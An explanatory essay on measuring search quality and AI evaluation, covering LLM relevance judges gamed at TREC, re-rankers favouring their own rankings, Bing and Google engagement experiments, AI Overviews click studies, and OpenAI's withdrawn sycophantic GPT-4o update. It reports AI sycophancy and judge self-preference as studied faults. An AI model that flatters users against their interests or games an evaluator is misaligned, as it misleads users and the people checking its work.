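A search engine and a judge both try to predict how good a result is for a query. The judge is useful only if its predictions are better than the engine's. In the past this was easy to ensure, because a search engine had only a few keywords and less than a second to answer, while human judges had a description of the task and much more time.

This advantage disappears if a search engine uses the same language model as the judge. Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz demonstrated this at TREC in 2024. They knew the organizers would use UMBRELA, a tool that judges relevance with a language model, so they entered a system that sorted its results by UMBRELA's ratings. As expected, UMBRELA rated the system well. The high score reflected the system's agreement with UMBRELA and was not evidence that it would help anyone find information.

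The effect can also occur without a deliberate trick. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) tested models that normally reorder search results as judges. The models rated their own rankings highest, followed by rankings from the same model family, and then all others. A company that used such a judge could choose a new ranking because it resembled the judge's own, even if users preferred a different one.

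Oard's complaint that Google was "teaching to the test" applies even more strongly if a language model both ranks and rates the pages, because it may miss the same faults in both tasks. Google already tunes its ranking to please human raters, but those raters read the pages themselves.

Banning language models from evaluation would not fully solve this. Thomas and colleagues point out that the same question arises when one medical expert helps to sort the documents and a similarly qualified expert judges them. A language model that needs several seconds and a lot of computing power to judge each result is impractical inside a live search engine. This offers some protection, but less as models become faster and need less computing power.

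Their preferred solution is to test the judge as well as the search engine. One way is to make results worse on purpose and check whether the judge detects the change, much as the arXiv.org study did with clicks. At Microsoft, they weakened spelling correction, synonym handling and the use of click data. Because the researchers control how much worse the results get, they can also find the smallest fault the judge can detect.

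They also recommend using several measures that are as different as possible, such as raters' scores and clicks, since an improvement on all of them is more likely to be real. But different measures can share a fault. Users may click on a title because it contains their search words, and a model may give the page a high rating for the same reason. The clicks and the rating would then agree even if the page didn't answer the query.

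Deliberately making search results worse can't reveal every fault in a judge either. To use the fertilizer map to test a judge, an engineer would first have to know that people didn't want it.

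## Long-term use as a third measure at Bing and Google

When raters and clicks disagree about a change, a search company can check whether people use its search engine more or less in the following weeks. People who keep getting poor results should eventually search less or go elsewhere, whatever they clicked on in the meantime. Microsoft and Google have both used this evidence, which needs careful interpretation because bad results can also make people search more.

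### The bug that raised Bing's revenue

Bing once ran a live experiment with a bug that gave users very poor results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user went up by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. The bug was therefore a great success by the two main long-term goals Microsoft's executives had for Bing, which were a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search.

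Users who didn't find what they wanted typed another query. People also clicked on ads more, because the ads hadn't got worse and looked better next to the bad results. If queries rose by 10% and revenue by 30%, the extra queries explain only part of the extra revenue, because each query also brought in about 18% more money (1.30 / 1.10 = 1.18).

Kohavi and colleagues compared this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere. Linden (2012) recalled a similar mistake at Amazon, where pop-up ads won A/B tests. Amazon kept the ads up for months, until staff could show that the pop-ups were making customers unhappy and reducing revenue in the long run.

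Google's managers knew about the problem too. In a 2019 email quoted in Near Media's *Is Google's engagement-hacking masking stalled growth?* (2024), Ben Gomes wrote that Google could "increase queries quite easily in the short term" in ways that were bad for users. His examples included turning off spelling correction or ranking improvements.

### Splitting queries into visits and effort

To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split Bing's monthly queries into three factors:

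distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends when the user has done nothing on the search engine for 30 minutes. A query repeated within 30 minutes counts only once.

An A/B test can't show whether a change attracts more users, because the company sets the size of each group. But it can measure the other two factors, which may move in opposite directions. The table uses invented numbers, chosen to match the 10% rise in queries.

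| | Normal results | Bad results, first month | Bad results, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | 8.00 | 7.84 | 7.00 |
| Queries per session | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Queries per user | 16.00 | 17.64 | 15.75 |

In the first month, people come back 2% less often but need 12.5% more queries per session, so the total number of queries rises by 10%. Later, more people lose patience and the total falls below its normal level. An engineer who looked only at queries per user would see a gain until sessions had dropped by 11%. The drop in sessions is an assumption, since Kohavi and colleagues did not report sessions per user for the experiment with the bug.

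Queries per session is hard to interpret by itself, because a lower number may mean that people found their answers sooner or that they gave up. Kohavi and colleagues wanted Bing to reduce it only if users still completed their tasks. They made sessions per user a key part of Bing's main measure of success in experiments because they assumed that satisfied users come back more often.

They would have preferred to count tasks but had no good way to identify them. Sessions are an imperfect substitute because someone who fails to find a recipe and tries again an hour later starts a second session, which looks the same as a satisfied user coming back with a new question.

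Bing still weighs revenue against measures of users' experience, including sessions per user, as Kohavi, Tang and Xu explain in *Introduction and Motivation*. In one experiment that Bing (2013) described, new site links raised revenue but made the user measures worse, probably because they took up too much of the page. Bing made up for the space by showing fewer ads on average. With that change, the feature still raised revenue by tens of millions of dollars a year and no longer hurt the user measures.

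### Why more users help more than more time

Even a good change to a search engine may hardly affect how often people visit it. People also differ a lot in how much they search, which makes a small effect hard to detect. A common rule of thumb for an A/B test with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect is

users needed in each group = 16 × (CV / δ)²

Here δ is the smallest proportional change the company wants to detect. CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of sessions per user divided by the mean. If CV is 1, the company needs 640,000 users in each group to detect a 0.5% change and 16 million in each to detect a 0.1% change.

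Running a test for longer usually makes the result more precise, because more people join the experiment. Kohavi and colleagues found that longer tests didn't make results for sessions per user more precise. The margin of error for a percentage change is roughly proportional to CV / √n, where CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean and n is the number of users. As a test continues, n grows, but so does CV, because most people have had only a session or two after one day, while after a month some have had one and others dozens.

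Over 31 days at Bing, the two effects nearly cancelled out, so CV / √n changed by less than 10%. Bing had to put more users into the test each day to get a more precise result.

Longer tests can still reveal delayed effects, and Kohavi and colleagues recommended running tests for at least a week because people search differently on different days. But they warned engineers not to read much into the first few days. Even if a change has no effect, the first day's result has a 67% chance of lying outside the margin of error that the test will have after three weeks. As more data comes in, a bad first result drifts towards zero, and an engineer hoping for success may mistake this for users starting to like the feature.

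The researchers found no experiment in which a significant effect became significant in the opposite direction because users got used to a change or tired of it. So Bing could not count on the rise in queries turning into a fall during a normal test, and it needed a measure that would show the harm sooner.

Some effects outlasted the experiments. Bing compared two groups for a week before a change, turned the change on for 47 days, and kept comparing them after turning it off. The difference in sessions per user took about three weeks to fade. In another case, a bug gave users a very bad experience, and three months later their behaviour had still not fully returned to normal. This shows that bad results can affect people's habits long after a company fixes them, though Kohavi and colleagues didn't say whether this was the bug that had raised revenue.

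Bing reused the same groups of users across experiments, so a harmless change could look bad if it was tested on people whom an earlier bug had put off. The researchers solved this by reshuffling the users for each experiment.

### Google's study of IS and search use

Google used long-term behaviour to check its raters. Nayak told the court that his colleagues had long believed, "almost as an article of faith", that raising the IS score made Google more helpful. They eventually tested this by looking at whether use rose and fell with IS, reasoning that people who found Google helpful would use it more often and for more tasks.

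When Google deliberately made its search results worse by one IS point, about twice the loss from removing Wikipedia, people used Google less. This finding is in a Google presentation that became exhibit UPX1082, but the size of the drop is redacted.

Within the range that Google tested, use fell roughly in proportion to the loss of IS. If a loss of one point reduces use by L, the loss of 0.113 points that Fox measured when he took away some of Google's user data would reduce it by about L/9. Outsiders don't know L, so they can't convert this into a number of searches.

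The data scientists who ran the study warned that the line might not continue beyond the range they tested. If Google made its results much worse, it might lose far more traffic than the line predicted. Google's measured lead over Bing was almost four points, so it would be risky to use the study to predict how many users Google would lose if it became as bad as Bing.

Nayak called the result "remarkable" because hardly any users notice when Google changes its ranking. He thought they still "subliminally" noticed whether search had got better, and he concluded that IS tracked how helpful Google was to its users as a whole.

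The study is useful evidence in the raters' favor because users never saw the raters' scores. If the scores had reflected only Google's own taste in web pages, we would not expect long-term use to track them. But a relation that holds on average can fail for some kinds of change. The map to the fertilizer company raised raters' scores without helping anyone, and a few such mistakes would hardly affect the overall relation.

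It is also unclear how far the result applies to page quality, where raters and clicks disagreed most. Nayak described a relation between use and IS, which combines relevance with reliability. If use depended mainly on relevance, IS could predict it well even if demoting clickbait had no effect on use. Google would need to change page quality alone and follow users for months to test Nayak's view that page quality is good in the long term. He didn't describe such an experiment.

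An average can also hide groups who are worse off. Suppose a change leads 90% of users to search 1% more and the other 10%, programmers who mostly ask technical questions, to search 5% less. If people in both groups normally search equally often, total use rises by 0.4% and the change looks like a success. Google would have to look at the programmers separately to see that they now have trouble finding answers.

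Use can stay high for reasons other than quality. Google is the default search engine on many phones and in many browsers, so people may keep using it out of habit or because they don't know of a better one. In that case, any fall in use understates how much worse their search results have become.

### Small losses and big ones

Ryan Moulton, who has worked on Google's ranking for more than 18 years, said he had set up such experiments. In May 2025 he complained on X about how the courts had interpreted his work, in posts collected by Search Engine Roundtable (2025). He wrote that people attempt fewer tasks when results are worse and more when they are better.

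This is consistent with what happened at Bing, because users can do fewer tasks and still enter more queries. Suppose a user normally does ten tasks a week with 1.5 queries each, or 15 queries in all. If worse results cut this to 9.5 tasks but raise the number of queries per task to 1.7, the total rises to about 16. Moulton agreed that more searches and more time for the same task were negatives, and said Google tried to count them that way.

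Moulton's main complaint was that a judge had mistaken big effects in Google's experiments for small ones. He understood the judge to have considered 1% basically zero. Near Media went further and repeated a claim that Google had made its rankings worse in a 2020 experiment "with no impact on revenue". Moulton could not say whether revenue was affected, because Google keeps its search and advertising staff so separate that he never learned the effect on ads.

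An engineer may be right to consider 1% a lot to lose by reordering results in a way that hardly anyone notices. A judge deciding whether Google has a monopoly may also be right to take the same figure as a sign that nearly all users will stay even if quality drops noticeably.

Moulton also objected to dividing the growth in use by the improvement in raters' scores, because both measurements are very noisy. Random errors in the scores make the relation look weaker than it is. If half of the variation in measured IS changes is random error, a line fitted to many experiments will be only half as steep as the true relation. Analysts could then find that better rankings increase use but underestimate by how much.

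### Short-term stand-ins for long-term use

A company that tests thousands of changes can't wait months for each result, so it needs short-term measures that predict what users will do later. Thomas and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, described two ways such a measure can fail. It can improve while the real goal stays the same or gets worse, or it can miss a real improvement. They thought use was a better sign of value than income, but still many steps away from the decisions engineers make.

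They gave examples from other companies. Netflix trained a recommendation system to predict clicks, which it did well, but subscriber retention did not improve. Spotify found that recommending music that fit listeners' immediate tastes made their listening less varied, although people who listened to more varied music were more likely to remain subscribers.

In July 2011, Bing's raters preferred the Wikipedia article for the query "mahjong" to a website where people could play the game. They had followed the guidelines correctly, since Wikipedia is broad and reliable. But users clicked on the game far more often, because most of them wanted to play. Bing still ranked Wikipedia higher. Everyone at Microsoft up to board level had committed to NDCG, which is calculated from raters' labels, and it was hard to get them to accept a loss on their most important measure.

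Sessions per user could not have settled the mahjong case in an ordinary test. Even a much better answer to one query would not noticeably change how often people visit Bing, because that query is a tiny share of all searches. Long-term use is more useful for checking whether a measure has been right across many changes.

Bing now checks every new rater-based measure in a similar way. According to Thomas and colleagues, it keeps a collection of past changes whose outcomes it is reasonably sure of, such as a change that reduced use, and a new measure should move in the direction that matches each outcome. Bing also compares the measure with gold labels, which searchers gave at or near the time of the search. An engineer can include spam or especially hard queries in these tests to check that the measure handles them.

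Thomas and colleagues noticed that as a search engine improves, people trust it with harder queries, so its scores from raters fall. A company that compared this year's score with last year's could mistake growing trust for declining quality. Testing both versions on the same queries avoids this problem but leaves out the harder queries that people have started to ask.

Economists and statisticians have developed ways to combine several short-term measures, such as the surrogate index by Athey and others, which *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) cites. A company uses past data to estimate how early behaviour predicts later behaviour, then applies that relation to a new experiment. For example, if each extra satisfied click per week has gone with 0.2% more visits over the next year, a change that adds two such clicks per week should raise visits by 0.4%.

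This works only if the change affects later visits through the behaviour the company has measured. A slightly slower results page might leave satisfied clicks unchanged but gradually annoy people, and the index would predict no loss of visits. The past relation between the measured behaviour and later visits also has to hold for the new change. Clicks that come from better results may lead to a very different number of visits than clicks that come from more tempting headlines.

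*PROXIMA* (2026) proposes scoring each possible stand-in on how strongly its results correlate with the long-term outcome, how often the two move in the same direction, and how often the relation breaks down within particular groups of users. Checking the groups separately could reveal losses like those of the programmers in the earlier example.

One of its tests simulated 30 A/B tests using data on 7,176 users of a short-video platform. The researchers compared personalised recommendations with random ones and checked how well early watch time, session starts and clicks predicted total watch time or retention. This was easier than judging most launches, because personalised and random videos differ much more than two versions of a search engine usually do.

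A stand-in that works for one product may also be wrong for another. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) found that people on a platform for browsing and saving content came back sooner after longer sessions. This held for every cut-off between short and long sessions that the researchers tried, from 2 to 38 minutes. With a cut-off of 20 minutes, the typical difference in return time was about 2.7 hours. Saving items and exploring varied content in depth predicted that people would keep using the platform, while a lot of shallow browsing was often a misleading sign.

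The study was observational, so some users may have stayed longer and returned sooner because they were keener. Even the prediction could fail on a search engine, where Kohavi and colleagues warned that long sessions may be a sign of frustration.

Companies can check their stand-in measures by keeping some users on an old version for a long time. Thomas and colleagues cite Facebook, which withheld new features from some users for six months, and Pinterest, which did so for a year. For its *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025), Google removed news results for 1% of users in eight EU countries and compared them with another 1%. Users stayed in the same group throughout, so those without news results on day 1 still had none on day 78. This let Google study how people adapted to the change as well as their first reaction.

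Long experiments are harder to run on a search engine that learns from clicks. If clicks from the test and control groups go into the same training data, a worse ranking shown to the test group can gradually affect the control group's results. The two groups then become more alike, and the measured difference is too small. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) cites research on this kind of interference. Training each version only on its own group's clicks would keep them apart, but a version shown to 1% of users would have only a hundredth of the usual clicks to learn from.

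## AI Overviews and the meaning of a missing click

Most click measures count a search without a click as a failure, but some people don't click because the results page has already answered their question. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) calls this good abandonment, provided the user didn't have to rephrase the query either.

### Searches that end without a click

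The three Google researchers sampled abandoned queries from a week of the company's search logs in autumn 2008. They counted a query as abandoned if the user neither clicked nor searched again within 24 hours. They sampled phone and PC queries separately, taking 400 of each from the US, 400 of each from Japan and 1,000 of each from China.

The researchers first judged from each query alone whether an ideal results page could answer it. A page can give the exchange rate for "1 USD in GBP", but someone who types "free ringtones" wants to download something. The researchers counted an ambiguous query as answerable if at least one likely meaning had a short answer, so the shares in the table are upper limits.

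| Abandoned queries that a results page could answer | US | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 54.8% | 49.8% | 32.3% |
| PCs | 31.8% | 23.3% | 19.0% |

They then checked whether Google's results page had shown an answer. For "taxi fare nyc from la guardia", a short answer existed but the page didn't show it, so the user probably left without it. On average, Google clearly or possibly answered 70% of the answerable queries on phones and 56% on PCs. By a rough calculation from these averages, almost one in three abandoned searches on phones, and about one in seven on PCs, may have given the user an answer.

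The logs didn't record what users wanted, so the researchers had to guess, as raters do. Someone who read the exchange rate on the results page would look the same in the logs as someone who lost their connection, because neither clicked.

Good abandonment can also make the better of two rankings lose a live experiment. In his 2016 talk, according to Sugarrae, Haahr described two pages that both answer the user's question. The first page's answer appears only on the page itself, while the second's also appears in its Google snippet, the short extract under the title. If Google puts the first page on top, the user has to click it, which looks like a success. Putting the second page on top lets the user read the answer in the snippet and leave, which saves the user a step but gets fewer clicks.

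Search companies would need to recognize good abandonment to correct for this. Even before search engines wrote their own answers, *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics* (Khabsa, Crook and colleagues, 2016) described predicting good abandonment as a hard problem.

### What AI Overviews changed

An AI Overview is an answer that a language model writes for a query, with links to its sources. Google usually puts it above the ordinary results. Google tested the feature in 2023 and released it more widely in 2024. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a custom version of Google's Gemini model writes the answer from web content that the search engine supplies, instead of relying only on what it learned in training. Google says it shows an Overview when it is confident of the quality and the Overview adds something to the ordinary results.

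A snippet can supply a date or an exchange rate, while an Overview can combine information from several pages to answer a question like "is coffee bad for your heart", which used to require visiting at least one website. Many more searches can therefore end well without a click. Failures can also be hard to notice, because a user may believe a well-written wrong answer and leave satisfied.

People click less when an Overview appears. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), users clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the Overview on only 1% of visits. UCLA Anderson Review reports that people ended their session on 26% of searches with a summary and 16% of those without.

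These comparisons don't show that Overviews caused the difference, because Google chooses which queries get one. Someone who asks for the date of the next full moon might not have clicked even without an Overview.

### An experiment that removed the Overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026) solved this problem in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* by removing Overviews for randomly chosen users. They recruited participants in the US through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and install an extension that recorded their searches and clicks. According to PPC Land, the researchers left out 19 people who worked as raters for Google because their searches wouldn't be typical.

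The remaining 1,065 people took part for two weeks each in January and February 2026. A control group of 396 saw Google as usual. For a second group of 374, the extension removed every Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent the last 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search interface. In the first two groups, over 95% later said they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

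The extension could detect when Google had tried to show an Overview, even if the extension then removed it. The researchers could therefore compare searches that triggered an Overview in both groups.

| Searches for which Google produced an Overview | Overview shown | Overview removed |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without such a click | 72% | 54% |
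| Clicks on ads, per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Overviews cut clicks to outside websites by 38% on searches where Google produced one. When Google produced no Overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if nothing else differed between them. Because Google produced Overviews for about 42% of searches, clicks across all searches fell by less, from 0.64 per search to 0.52, or 19%.

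*The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) gives a revised figure of 39.8%. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*, the researchers swapped the two groups after the first two weeks, and the difference in clicks reversed. The difference is therefore unlikely to have arisen because one group contained people who click more.

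Almost all of the effect came from Overviews at the very top of the page, where removing them raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search. Removing Overviews lower down made no difference. But Google chose where each Overview appeared, so the queries that got one at the top may also have differed from those that got one lower down.

### What the satisfaction ratings can show

At the end, participants rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and how easily they found things, each from 1 to 5. The groups with and without Overviews both averaged about 4 on all three questions, even though people who had lost the Overviews clicked more.

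The AI Mode group clicked even less than the control group, at 0.36 clicks per search, and was much less happy. It rated Google 2.9 for both satisfaction and quality, and 3.2 for ease. Many people in this group dropped out or found ways around AI Mode, which makes the comparison less reliable, but those who stayed probably disliked it least. Fewer clicks went with unchanged satisfaction in one case and much lower satisfaction in the other, so an engineer who saw only the clicks couldn't have told the two cases apart.

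The ratings show that the survey could detect a large difference but may have missed a small one. In Seufert's podcast *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal said people might forget a slight gain in convenience by the end of two weeks. Most searches also had no Overview. If each Overview made a search 0.1 points more satisfying, and people averaged over all their searches when giving a rating, their ratings would rise by only about 0.04 points.

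The experiment also covered only desktop computers. In 2008 good abandonment seemed much more common on phones, so Overviews may help phone users more.

Agarwal and Sen's experiment also can't settle whether Overviews make people search more. Google's head of search, Liz Reid, said they do in an interview transcribed in Search Engine Roundtable's *Watch Google's Liz Reid Interviewed By WSJ On AI Search* (2025). The experiment found no meaningful difference. People without Overviews made about five fewer searches than the control group's average of 98, but the margin of error was about 17 searches either way, so the experiment would probably have missed a 10% increase.

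### Google's claim about quick visits

Google argues that the lost clicks were mostly worth little. Reid (2025) wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that people who ask about the next full moon "may be satisfied with the initial response and not click further". She also said, without giving figures, that total clicks to websites had been "relatively stable" over the past year and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", those after which users "don't quickly click back", much like the long clicks in Navboost.

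In April 2026, Liz Reid said that AI Overviews mainly reduced "bounce clicks", according to Search Engine Land's *Google's Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*. She said that people who wanted to spend five minutes reading an article would still do so.

A stable total number of clicks is compatible with the experiment. If Overviews cut clicks per search by 19%, a 23% rise in searches would make up for it. But websites might then have received even more visits without Overviews, so the total doesn't show whether the feature reduces their traffic.

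Reid's "bounce clicks" also include both people who see the fact they wanted and leave, and people who come straight back because the page disappointed them. Avoiding a disappointing page clearly helps the user, but avoiding a successful visit saves a few seconds at most. The website loses a visitor in both cases.

*The bounce-click defence is a measurement story, and Google is losing it*, a commentary by a search marketer, replies that if Overviews had spared people worthless visits, removing Overviews should have made people less satisfied, but it didn't. This is a fair objection to Reid's statement that people are "happier", for which she published no data. But equal satisfaction doesn't show that the lost visits were valuable. Looking up the full moon on a website may take so little effort that nobody remembers it in a survey two weeks later.

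What people did after clicking is better evidence. In their registry entry, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), Agarwal and Sen had planned to record this, and they added the findings to the revised paper. Search Engine Journal reports that in both groups, about four in ten same-tab clicks led back to the search results, and about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds without any interaction. Time spent on the website didn't differ significantly either.

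The revised figures are 62 clicks per 100 searches without Overviews and 37 with them. If 18% of clicks led to very short visits in both groups, there were about 11 short visits without Overviews and 7 with them, so only 4 or 5 of the 25 lost clicks would have been short visits. If 80% of the lost clicks had been short, the group without Overviews would have had about 27 short visits, or 43% of its clicks instead of 18%. This assumes that people who clicked despite an Overview would have made the same clicks without it.

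The experiment is therefore good evidence against the claim that Overviews remove mostly very short visits, but weaker evidence against the milder claim that lost clicks were somewhat more likely to be short. A visit in which someone reads one fact in 15 seconds and closes the tab also doesn't count as short here, though Reid might call it a visit of little value. The researchers couldn't see whether visitors bought anything. Sen accepted that Google might be measuring something else, or using a much larger sample.

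### Who has the missing data

Google could settle much of this by hiding Overviews from a random sample of users, as it did with news results in Europe. It would need to publish how long visits lasted with and without Overviews for the same kinds of query, on phones and computers, and how often people had to search again. It could also ask some users right after a search whether they had found what they needed. Agarwal assumed that Google had already run such experiments. In spring 2026, Search Engine Journal's *Google Pushes "Bounce Clicks" Explanation For AI Overview Traffic Loss* noted that Google had made its case for a year without publishing supporting data.

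Website owners can measure what a visit was worth, such as in sales and new subscriptions, but they can't see visits that never happened. In June 2026, Google still gave them no click data for its AI features, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Head Of Search* (2026). It now shows them their clicks and click-through rates from Overviews and AI Mode, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* on December 1. These figures don't show how many visits Overviews prevented.

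One website opted out of Google's AI features and estimated that they had supplied 21% of its clicks from Google (Southern, 2026, *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*). But when a single website opts out, Google can still show an Overview above its link using content from other websites, so the test can't measure how many clicks the website would get if there were no Overviews at all.

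### Satisfaction, accuracy and visits

A click count records whether somebody visited a website. Search companies have also used it to judge whether users were satisfied and whether the results were good, which made more sense when most answers required a visit. For the coffee query, a search could now end in any of these ways:

| What the user does | Satisfied? | Got a right answer? | Visited a website? |
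|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a correct Overview and stops | Yes | Yes | No |
| Believes a wrong Overview and stops | Yes | No | No |
| Finds nothing useful and gives up | No | No | No |
| Clicks on the hospital's page and reads it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clicks on clickbait and believes it | Yes | No | Yes |

The first three searches look the same in a click count, although only the first went well for the user. A satisfaction survey would separate the third from the other two, but it wouldn't show that the Overview in the second was wrong.

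Somebody has to check the answer itself to find that mistake. Users rarely do, since so few open the cited sources. Participants in the experiment rated their impression of the quality of Google's information, but nobody tested whether the Overviews were correct. A rater or an expert could do that. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* examines both the quality of the sources and whether the claims in an Overview match them. Both checks matter because an Overview can accurately repeat a bad source or misreport a good one.

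Even a correct answer that satisfies the user can deprive a website of a visit it needed. In November 2026, Reid called a page built only to tell people the time zone in Japan "just not that useful" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI*). The page may not be useful to someone who has just read the answer on Google, but its owner may have earned advertising money from each short visit. Agarwal and Sen point out that visits also help publishers win subscribers and learn what readers want. If publishers lose too much of this income, they may write fewer of the pages that future Overviews would need as sources.

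## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A person who believes a wrong AI Overview can leave Google satisfied. Makers of AI chatbots have a harder version of this problem, because they can train a chatbot to give more of the answers users say they like. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users had liked the update in a live experiment, but some of OpenAI's testers had doubts. The company withdrew it within days because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users even when that is inaccurate or against their interests.

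OpenAI briefly explained the withdrawal in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29. On May 2, its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account of how the company had trained and tested the update. Later that year, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) added details from inside the company in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They and their colleagues at the New York Times had interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

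### Training and testing the update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, mostly to improve its personality and helpfulness. To make an update, engineers first train a base model on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the training system scores them, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers that score well. These scores are called reward signals. Some depend on whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. Others depend on whether users like it or it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

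The April update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also used fresher data and changed the model's memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

Users' preferences had influenced GPT-4o even before this. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in a Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, that ChatGPT asked users millions of times a day to choose between two answers. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on these choices, a method that staff called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". Some employees had warned that relying too much on such signals could make the model unsafe. Low (2025) reposted the article in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

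For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, and compared those in an A/B test on a small share of users. The winner was known internally as HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

By then OpenAI had several kinds of evidence about the update.

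| Evidence | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly malicious requests, plus sensitive topics such as suicide and health | Among the best versions |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, and how often people used the chatbot | Users liked it |
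| Expert testers | How the model came across in conversation | Some thought it "felt" slightly off |

None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI already knew it was a fault, since the Model Spec told the assistant not to "flatter [users] or agree with them all the time", as Fortune pointed out. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

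The accounts differ on how clearly the testers described the problem. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more worried about the model's tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to praise the user. Three employees said the team had set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. The team may have discussed the problem without recording it as a formal test result, but the employees described a much more specific warning than OpenAI did.

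OpenAI had to decide whether a few experts' impressions were enough to hold back an update that had scored well in tests and pleased users. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

### Four days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24, and it reached everyone the next day. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced that it had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". Users soon complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the chatbot answered that it "has potential".

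By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, because this was the quickest way to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

The previous version, called GG internally, was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to roll back past GG because it had brought gains in maths, science and coding.

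The withdrawal removed the worst version without solving the problem. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't account for most of the crises over those months. Doctors and OpenAI disagree about how much chatbots contribute to such crises.

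### How a second reward signal can outweigh the first

OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This influence can weaken even if the signal still gives flattery the same low scores.

Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into the soggy cereal café. An honest answer explains why few people would pay for soggy cereal and suggests trying a market stall first. A flattering answer praises the user's vision and urges them to go ahead. The main reward signal scores the honest answer at 8 out of 10 and the flattering one at 5. A second signal predicts how much users will like each answer, and gives them 5 and 9. The training system combines the two:

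combined score = (1 − w) × main score + w × user score

Here w is the weight of the user score, from 0 to 1.

| Weight of user score (w) | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 5.0 | Honest |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 5.8 | Honest |
| 0.4 | 6.8 | 6.6 | Honest |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 7.0 | Flattering |

The two answers receive equal reward when w is 3/7, or about 0.43. Above that, the flattering answer receives more reward in training, although the honest one still scores 3 points higher on the main signal.

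Milder flattery wins at a much lower weight. Suppose a third answer mentions the risks but opens with some undeserved praise, and scores 7 on the main signal and 9 with users. It overtakes the honest answer when w exceeds 0.2. At a weight of 0.4, the blatant flattery would still score below the honest answer, but the mild flattery would score one point above it. A tester who talked to a model trained with that weight might well find it slightly off without being able to point to a terrible answer.

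Several changes can also combine to produce an effect that none of them has alone. If the honest answer starts 3 points ahead of the flattering one and each of three changes cuts that lead by 1.2, the honest answer still leads by 1.8 after any one change and by 0.6 after any two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.6. Engineers who tested each change separately would have seen the honest answer win every time.

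Reinforcement learning can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in behaviour. Each time a flattering answer scores higher, training makes flattery more likely, and over many prompts the model can end up producing it routinely.

These numbers are invented, because OpenAI's real scores and weights are not public. It is also unclear how much each change contributed. OpenAI first blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. In its second account, it described a combination of changes and called this an early assessment. It added that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI's teams had traced the problem to giving too much weight to conversations that users liked. All three explanations include user feedback, but a test of the same update without the thumbs data would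 be stronger evidence of its role.

### The decision compared with a search launch

OpenAI's expert testers knew the Model Spec well and judged the model against it, much as Google's raters judge results against Google's guidelines. The users in the A/B test provided the live evidence.

| | Google's page-quality changes | The GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
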